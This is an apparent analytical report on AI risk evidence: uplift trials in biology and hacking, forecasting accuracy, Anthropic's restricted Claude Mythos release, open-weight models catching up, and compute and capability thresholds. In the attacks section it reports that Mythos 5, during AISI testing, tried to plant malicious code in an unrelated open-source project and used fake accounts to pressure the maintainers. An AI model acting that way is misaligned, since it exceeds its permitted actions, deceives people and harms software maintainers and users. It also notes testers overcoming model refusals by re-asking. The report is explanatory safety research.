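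Because so few people finished, the main comparison was weak. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so if AI had doubled the odds, the researchers would more likely than not have reported "no significant difference".

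They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made people a quarter less likely to succeed, or more than two and a half times as likely. The trial is good evidence against a fivefold improvement with the models of mid-2025, but not against a moderate one.

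A model could beat virologists on a test and still be of little use to a beginner, partly because experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Some of the work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

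More skilled users might have got more from the models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. But those who used AI most did no better at growing cells, so more practice might not have been enough. The trial may also have made the work easier than it would be in reality, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

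The evidence is mixed. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. Both findings could be true if AI helps more with single procedures, as it seems to have done with cell culture, than with a long sequence in which any mistake can ruin the result.

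### The forecasters who expected more uplift

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. This time most of them overestimated AI's performance.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
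| Virologists | 30% | 40% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest away, although the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. The virologists mainly misjudged how hard the work would be for beginners, perhaps because they had forgotten what it was like to be one. The ratio between their two medians implies that AI would improve success by a third, which is close to the estimate from all five tasks, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling.

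Of the 65 people who answered again after Parry and colleagues returned with the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Participants expected the success rate with AI to reach only 7 per cent in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. They said they would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7 per cent if a repeat found a fivefold uplift. So they thought a lack of practical skill was only one of several obstacles to an outbreak.

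Specialists had therefore predicted the test score too late and its practical effect too early. An official who heard only about the test would have concluded that experts underestimate AI, or that they exaggerate it after hearing only about the trial. The trial's models were also soon out of date. Nearly eight months passed between its first session and publication, long enough for the hacking time horizon to triple at AISI's February rate. Nobody knows whether practical biological uplift is growing nearly that fast, and without a repeat of the trial, the 2025 result is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

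### What forecasting tournaments found

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted events related to AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By September 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

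| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes were not independent, since faster progress in AI made all of them more likely. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. Each group is more fairly described as making one large error about the speed of AI than four separate errors, and the superforecasters' error was larger.

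The experts may not have understood AI better, though. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. People who work on a technology may be more optimistic about it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast and less accurate when it is slow. Across the questions scored so far, the two groups were about equally accurate.

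Neither group has proved better calibrated on harm. In the same tournament, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 9 per cent, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, and forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions barely correlated with their views on long-term risk. A forecaster who underestimated AI's mathematics scores could still be right that AI will do little damage.

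More recent forecasts have had similar trouble. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task that any model would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

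### When to trust a trend

The panel's experts would have forecast a higher number if they had extended METR's recent trend. They expected growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, but the doubling time since late 2024 had been 4.2 months. At that faster rate, the record would have reached about six hours by the end of December. Whether or not they meant to, the experts had assumed that progress would soon slow.

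In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters likewise failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but showed no advantage over the formula. The formula did well partly because some questions were about things that change slowly, so its success does not show that trends are always reliable. Still, anyone who predicts slower progress than the trend ought to have a reason.

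Extending a trend can also underestimate progress. A constant doubling time, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, only summarises past models, which developers built with the methods and money of their time. It is easy to mistake that line for a law. AISI's estimate of an eight-month doubling time was out of date within three months.

Another example concerns how long a problem AI can solve without writing out its reasoning, which matters because people supervise models partly by reading that reasoning. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, put that model at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Because the model solved nearly all of the tasks, the likely range was wide, from eight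 minutes to an hour, but even eight minutes is more than the researchers had expected by 2028.

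## Restricting access to gain time: Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a little over 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability was well ahead of AISI's trend, and withheld it from everyone else. The company expected others to build similar models soon, and wanted the organisations behind the most important software to find and fix its flaws first. By November anyone could download a model with roughly the same hacking ability. Defenders had by then found far more flaws than they had fixed, and reports of attacks involving AI had more than doubled since 2025, but there had been no general collapse of computer security.

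### From 50 organisations to the public

The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

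That took two months. On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms, according to its launch document. Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went only to trusted partners. Fable 5 went to everyone, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions on certain subjects in hacking or biology. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that at least 95 per cent of sessions involved no switch to the older model.

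The older model, Opus 4.8, was weaker at hacking but not harmless. In one test of complete simulated attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7 per cent of runs and Opus 4.8 in 16.6 per cent. If that test is a fair guide, the safeguard cut the hacking ability available to users by about half, and any refusals by Opus 4.8 would have cut it further.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic apologised to its customers and restored access on 1 July. An executive order that June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government early and disclaimed any licence requirement. Lawfare's analysis called the result a licensing system in practice.

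In October Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for. By then it was deciding which customers could use a model for hacking, rather than trying to keep the whole model from the public.

### Could Mythos do what Anthropic claimed?

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner doesn't want. Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills, but the evidence is much stronger for writing exploits.

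In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to write exploits for flaws already found in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times (results quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

Outside analysts later reached a similar conclusion with more data. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Defenders who had planned by the trend would have expected such a model in about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April, was about three months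 ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

Those intervals overlap, and some people had concluded that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI gave two reasons for the confusion. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, which hides any difference between them.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing paid for an enormous amount of searching, and a thorough search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising those flaws is easier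 than finding them, as Mythos Preview did, without being told which flaws to look for.

Daniel Stenberg's project, curl, was a harder test because its developers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five problems, of which one was a real but minor flaw and four were false. Stenberg saw no evidence that it found flaws better than the earlier tools had. This result is evidence against a great leap in finding flaws, but it covers only one program, which had been checked more thoroughly than most software.

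Anthropic also said that Mythos Preview had found "thousands" of serious flaws, most of which the company could not describe until someone had fixed them. That figure was based on 198 reports that people had reviewed by hand. A random sample of that size can estimate the share of sound reports to within about seven percentage points, so the claim could be reasonable. But if the reviewers started with the most convincing reports, the rest would be worse.

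Outsiders could check a few of the published examples. Anthropic said the model had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison looked up the fix, which OpenBSD had issued on 25 March, and found that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

### What happened to attacks

Anthropic warned that if such abilities spread to people who would misuse them, the consequences "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, was less careful, saying it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). Both statements are about what would happen after the ability spread. Attacks in the spring and summer of 2026, when no equivalent was available to download, are therefore weak evidence of whether the warnings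 were right.

The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 software flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 per cent, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The number of exploited flaws therefore at least doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. The damage did not necessarily double, because one flaw in a common program can matter more than hundreds of others.

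The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) counts published reports of attacks in which someone used, or probably used, AI. The table's right-hand column gives the cases in which AI ran the attack alone or with limited human help.

| Year | Reported attacks | Run largely by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The change in how attackers used AI is more striking than the growth in the number of recorded attacks. Some of that growth must come from greater interest in the subject. The site's compilers warn that they count only the attacks that people noticed and wrote up. For 201 of the 289 attacks, they found only one independent publisher. The list also includes frauds that used cloned voices and faces, such as the Arup theft, and these have nothing to do with the skills that made Mythos notable.

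The list probably misses some of the attacks that matter most here. Much of the best evidence comes from AI companies that monitor their own customers. Nobody can monitor a model that a criminal has downloaded, so as attackers move to open-weight models, the list may include a smaller share of their attacks.

Two cases from October 2026 illustrate the newer attacks. Both were serious crimes, but of a familiar kind. In the first, researchers had used AI to find a pair of ten-year-old flaws in PHP, the language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. A hacker with suspected links to China then used an AI-assisted exploit for those flaws to take full control of 25 servers and break into a network affiliated with the US government (The Hacker News, *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*, 2026). In the second, ransomware gangs used AI to carry out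 break-ins, with a person approving the steps, and targeted an estimated 62 organisations (The Hacker News, *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions*, 2026).

One attempted attack came from Mythos 5 itself. In July, AISI was testing the model on a hacking problem it could not solve within the rules. *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026) reports that the model tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainers to accept it. The maintainers refused. Choosing trustworthy users does not prevent this kind of failure, since AISI was about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic could have found.

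### Did AI help beginners attack?

The best experiment on how much AI helps people hack used older models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial in which 157 people attempted three complete attacks on practice systems between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest did not.

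Most of the differences were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, the share of people who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical training. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices benefited most at the start. Aguirre and colleagues suggest this is because AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

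Refusals also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them had a request refused, and 40 per cent of those had to ask again at least three times. A criminal who downloads a model and removes its safeguards would not have this problem. The trial is reasonable evidence that the public models of 2025 did not turn beginners into capable hackers. It is weak evidence about Mythos, whose main contribution is writing exploits, because a lack of exploits may be what stopped participants in the harder attacks.

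### How long could the restriction last?

Restricting Mythos could delay attackers only until they could get the same ability elsewhere. GPT-5.5 came close almost immediately, but OpenAI could still refuse or ban its users. For criminals, the delay ends when a comparable open-weight model appears, because users can remove its safeguards and its developer can't withdraw it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, measured this delay by finding which closed model each open one performed most like. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months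 before it. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. A long attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI overcame this by asking again. So an attacker who waits a few months for an open model may be able to make many more attempts for the same money, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

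That same July, American and British government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models. In October Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Their figure is higher than AISI's, but they used a different index and model, so it does not mean that the gap had widened. The lag was longer in hacking than in general ability, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months for early 2026.

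None of this showed how soon an open model would match Mythos. AISI said its July result could not predict whether open developers would repeat that spring's jump. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the normal trend. If open models stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would need 11 to 14 months to catch up, which would take them to between March and June 2027.

They needed about seven months. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it had matched Mythos 5, which is slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, on three new practice networks with stronger defences than the old ones. Three networks are not many, and neither model completed the hardest one AISI tried them on. Still, the delay was not unusually long, even though the lead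 in April had been unusually large.

Moonshot had also tried to make the model less dangerous by reducing the amount of hacking material in the training data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model might have been even better at hacking otherwise. But a model that is very good at programming may not need many examples of hacking to learn to hack. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning.

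### What defenders did with the time

Some Glasswing partners used the months well. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the latest models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare, which protects websites, found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. This helped Cloudflare decide which minor flaws to fix. Partners with large security teams could act on such findings at once.

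Volunteers who maintain free software mostly could not fix their flaws in the time gained. In a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 per cent were therefore marked as fixed, and if those fixes took seven months, the rest would take another 13 years at the same pace. Actual progress was probably better, because maintainers may fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and sensible maintainers fix the worst flaws first. But the work was not nearly finished when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out.

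Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit but had not sped up defence as much. Someone has to write a fix, test it and get everybody to install it. Yang thought the imbalance could be temporary if AI became able to install fixes without interrupting websites.

Publishing a fix can even help attackers. Open-source developers often post a fix publicly before users get the update, and anyone who reads it can work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for Firefox. It produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. One of them let a website copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it. An attacker would still have to lure people to the site, as Lambert points out, but a small gang could now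 afford the expensive part of the job.

The PHP flaws showed how little time defenders now have. On 21 October CISA said it had not seen anyone exploit them. On 26 October it added them to its list of flaws under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies three days to repair their systems.

Hurrying has its own risks. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email failed for more than 450 million users, American aviation authorities stopped flights nationwide, several banks had disruptions and the NSA's classified internal network went down. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, every affected organisation said the cause was not a hack, and most blamed a failed upgrade or repair. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress they were trying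 to close gaps that AI had found. That report relied on three anonymous sources, so the link to AI is plausible but not established.

Former security officials made the same general point in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026), saying that pressure to repair software quickly makes failures more likely. *'What the hell is going on?'* (Geller, 2026) explains that old systems are the worst affected because they were not designed for constant changes. If the Washington Sun's sources were right, the most visible harm of the year came from the defence against AI-assisted attacks, though the April announcement had mentioned only attacks.

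### Was Anthropic right to hold it back?

Simon Willison, an independent programmer, conceded on the day of the announcement that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". He supported the restriction anyway, mainly because people with nothing to sell had already raised the alarm. Maintainers of Linux and curl had described a sudden rise in good AI-written reports before Anthropic said anything about Mythos. He thought the public could reasonably wait while trusted teams got a head start.

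Critics including Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Cal Newport thought Anthropic had exaggerated. The curl result and AISLE's claim support them on finding flaws, but Epoch AI's index contradicts them on exploits.

The company had a commercial interest. Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they put into the model and $125 for every million it produced. Sceptics can also cite the timing of the public release, though it is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it looks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from thinking no existing safeguards were good enough to a public release in less than three months. But Anthropic had said in April that it was working on safeguards for such a release, and Fable 5 did not offer the public the ability that had caused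 the alarm.

In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, wrote that if Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden break. After a month of serious flaws and break-ins, he still largely held that view but was "nervous about it", and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people maintain software. Much of his disagreement with those who predicted disaster is about what counts as one, a distinction that would not matter to a hospital that lost its records for a week.

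Another objection is that no such control can last. TechCrunch compared the restrictions on these models with the government's attempt to contain PGP. The comparison fits open-weight models, which people can copy as freely as PGP, but not Mythos, which runs on computers that Anthropic controls. In June the government made the company switch off two models within days of their release, which it could never have done to PGP once the program was abroad. But the order had no effect on Z.ai or Moonshot, which are outside American control, so the restrictions could gain only as much time as those companies needed to catch up.

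### The comparison with GPT-2

People often cite GPT-2 as a reason to doubt the warning about Mythos. The table compares the two cases on the five assumptions behind any call for restriction.

| Assumption | GPT-2, 2019 | Mythos, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The technology has the ability | Passable text about half the time on familiar subjects | Working exploits; real flaws that developers then fixed |
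| The wrong people can get it | Students released a copy after six months | Comparable open-weight model after about seven months |
| They choose it over existing tools | Little reason to, since writing was already cheap | Good reason to, since few people can write exploits |
| Harm follows despite the defences | No strong evidence of misuse in nine months | More reported attacks, and more of them run by AI |
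| The restriction prevents it | Time for research on detection and credibility | Time to repair software, of which defenders used part |

The cases differ most in why anyone would want the model. Propagandists in 2019 were short of readers rather than text, so a text generator was less useful to them. Many hackers have plenty of targets but lack the skill to attack them, and a model could supply that skill. OpenAI had only imagined a highly skilled opponent, but Chinese state hackers had already used Anthropic's models in 2025.

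Delay was also more useful in 2026 than it had been with GPT-2, because developers can repair software flaws, while nobody could repair the problem of convincing text. If a developer fixed a flaw before November, users of Kimi K3.1 Pro could not exploit it on an updated machine. The low rate of repair is therefore a stronger criticism of Glasswing than the charge that Anthropic wanted publicity.

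Competitors took almost the same time to catch up in both cases, although Mythos must have been far harder to copy than a model that two students could rebuild. It would be rash to expect the next restriction of this kind to gain much more than half a year.

The warnings about Mythos will get a proper test in 2027, because a comparable model has been free to download only since November 2026. Lambert observed that people who fear open-weight models have made a testable prediction, that these models will cripple computer systems on a scale not seen before. A fair test would compare the number and cost of successful break-ins before and after that November, and count outages caused by rushed repairs separately. Epoch AI made a more modest prediction in June that is easier to check. It expected a large rise in successful attacks if such models became widely available and people did not repair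 their software much faster.

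## How danger thresholds for AI are written and changed today

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, although no threshold in the company's safety policy required it to. The policy covered biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking.

Most formal thresholds for AI are based on either compute or capability. Laws tend to use compute, the amount of calculation that went into training a model, while companies tend to use capability, meaning what the model can do. Compute is a poor guide to danger but is much easier to measure than capability, which tracks danger more closely. Governments and companies can loosen or tighten nearly all of these thresholds, and several have already done both.

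### Counting the calculations

A rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict the next token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more operations.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. This is just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, and another 1.7 trillion tokens would take the model over it. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, would need almost nine months to do the original 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

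Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the computation used in training. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. Yet DeepSeek reported that its model did better than Meta's on most tests. The two models fell on opposite sides of the threshold because DeepSeek's was trained more efficiently, and the weaker model was the one treated as dangerous.

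### Compute thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training and safety tests |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Testing, measures against serious risks, incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Incident reports, plus a published safety framework from the largest companies |
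| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar duties from January 2027 |

President Biden's order set a threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general one, because a small model trained on genetic data might be dangerous even if it could not hold a conversation. The order told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so the reporting requirement ended before the department could show whether it would keep the thresholds up to date.

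Under the European law, a model that exceeds 10²⁵ is only presumed to pose the risks, and its company can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below the threshold that it considers just as capable. This could cover an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3, but somebody would first have to assess what the model can do, and the threshold was meant to make that assessment unnecessary.

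California's law has no such procedure for individual models. Its compute threshold includes later training as well as the original run, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers are exempt from those duties, although their models could be just as dangerous.

### Which way should the number move?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls nearly threefold a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a threefold yearly gain in efficiency as an illustration. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10²⁴ in a year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two.

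European negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year, a developer could match a model at that threshold with about 3.7 × 10²³ operations by December 2026. The rate is uncertain, and Epoch AI's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. That range would put the requirement after two years between 3.6 × 10²³ and 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. If AI systems now doubled the pace of efficiency gains, the two-year figure would be about 1.2 × 10²³.

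This suggests that regulators should keep lowering the threshold. But Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs were also growing four- or fivefold a year. A threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models would have to rise just as fast, from 10²⁵ to about 2 × 10²⁶ in two years. By then it would be almost 200 times as high as a threshold that tracked a fixed ability.

The European law gives reasons both to raise and to lower its threshold. It defines the abilities it covers as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, which implies a rising threshold. But it also requires the Commission to take account of better algorithms, which implies a falling one. MTOPS limits had a simpler problem, which was that a growing number of ordinary computers exceeded them each year. A fixed compute threshold can cover more and more ordinary models while missing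 efficient ones that are just as capable as the models it was meant to cover.

Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does when it answers a question. Reasoning models can do much better if they run for longer, so two models with the same training compute may differ greatly in what they can do for a user willing to pay for the extra computation.

### Limits on AI chips

US export rules set thresholds for the chips that train and run AI models. The measure is total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The Commerce Department requires a licence to sell chips rated 4,800 or more to China and some other countries.

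Less powerful chips also need a licence if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. This makes it harder for buyers to get round the limit by combining many small chips, as they once did with clusters of slow computers.

The department added that rule in October 2023 after Nvidia had worked around the original limit of October 2022. That limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia sold China a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400. After the 2023 change, Nvidia designed the H20, whose rating of 2,368 was just below the 2,400 at which a chip of its density needed a licence. The H20 was slow at the calculations used in training, but its fast memory made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too.

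The department loosened its policy in January 2026. Chips rated 4,800 or more still need a licence for China, but officials now consider applications case by case if the rating is below 21,000 and the memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is rated about 20,900, and Nvidia's H200 about 15,800. President Trump had announced a month earlier that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The department seems to have chosen numbers that fitted particular products, much as the 1999 MTOPS limit fitted a server with eight Pentium processors. It also made the change by regulation, without the report to Congress that the 1997 law had required for each rise in the computer limits.

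### If a model can do this

Capability thresholds are usually written as if-then rules: if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y in place. Anthropic published the first policy with such thresholds in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

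One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological or chemical weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A higher threshold covers new kinds of weapon. A model crosses that threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world whom the team would otherwise need.

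These definitions measure uplift, so the result depends heavily on the baseline. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar comparison with the tools of 2021. Fixing the date keeps a series of small increases from going unnoticed. If each of ten successive models raises a novice's chance of success by 10% relative to the model before, no single release looks alarming, but the last model makes success 2.6 times as likely as it was before the first.

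A company must also decide where the burden of proof lies. If its threshold is a doubling of a novice's chance of success, it could add safeguards only once a study shows a doubling, or it could keep safeguards in place until a study rules one out. The choice matters a great deal because most studies, including the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, neither show a doubling nor rule one out.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

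Anthropic's first policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The second level covered the models of the time, and the third added stronger protection against misuse and model theft. The company left the fourth and higher levels largely undefined. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

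Some requirements in the first version of Anthropic's policy soon proved hard to meet. It called for tests every three months and a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and could not predict such a margin with confidence using its methods. It extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was still well short of each threshold.

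Under the new requirement, a model needed stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could make a good case that it was safe without them. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make that case for biological and chemical weapons, so it activated the third level for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate programs that check questions and answers and block dangerous ones.

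Nine months later, the company still did not know whether the precaution had been necessary. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the post introducing version 3 that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests. The company said it therefore could not argue that the risk was low, but that passing the tests did not show the risk was high. Longer studies had not settled the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time the studies finished.

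### Version 3 drops the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, which no longer implied that the company would stop developing or releasing models if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. It now separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and moved the most demanding safeguards, such as protecting models from theft by foreign states, to the recommendations.

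Anthropic gave three reasons: the evidence on whether models had crossed a threshold was too ambiguous to persuade others to act, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could not meet the highest requirements by itself. It also argued that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

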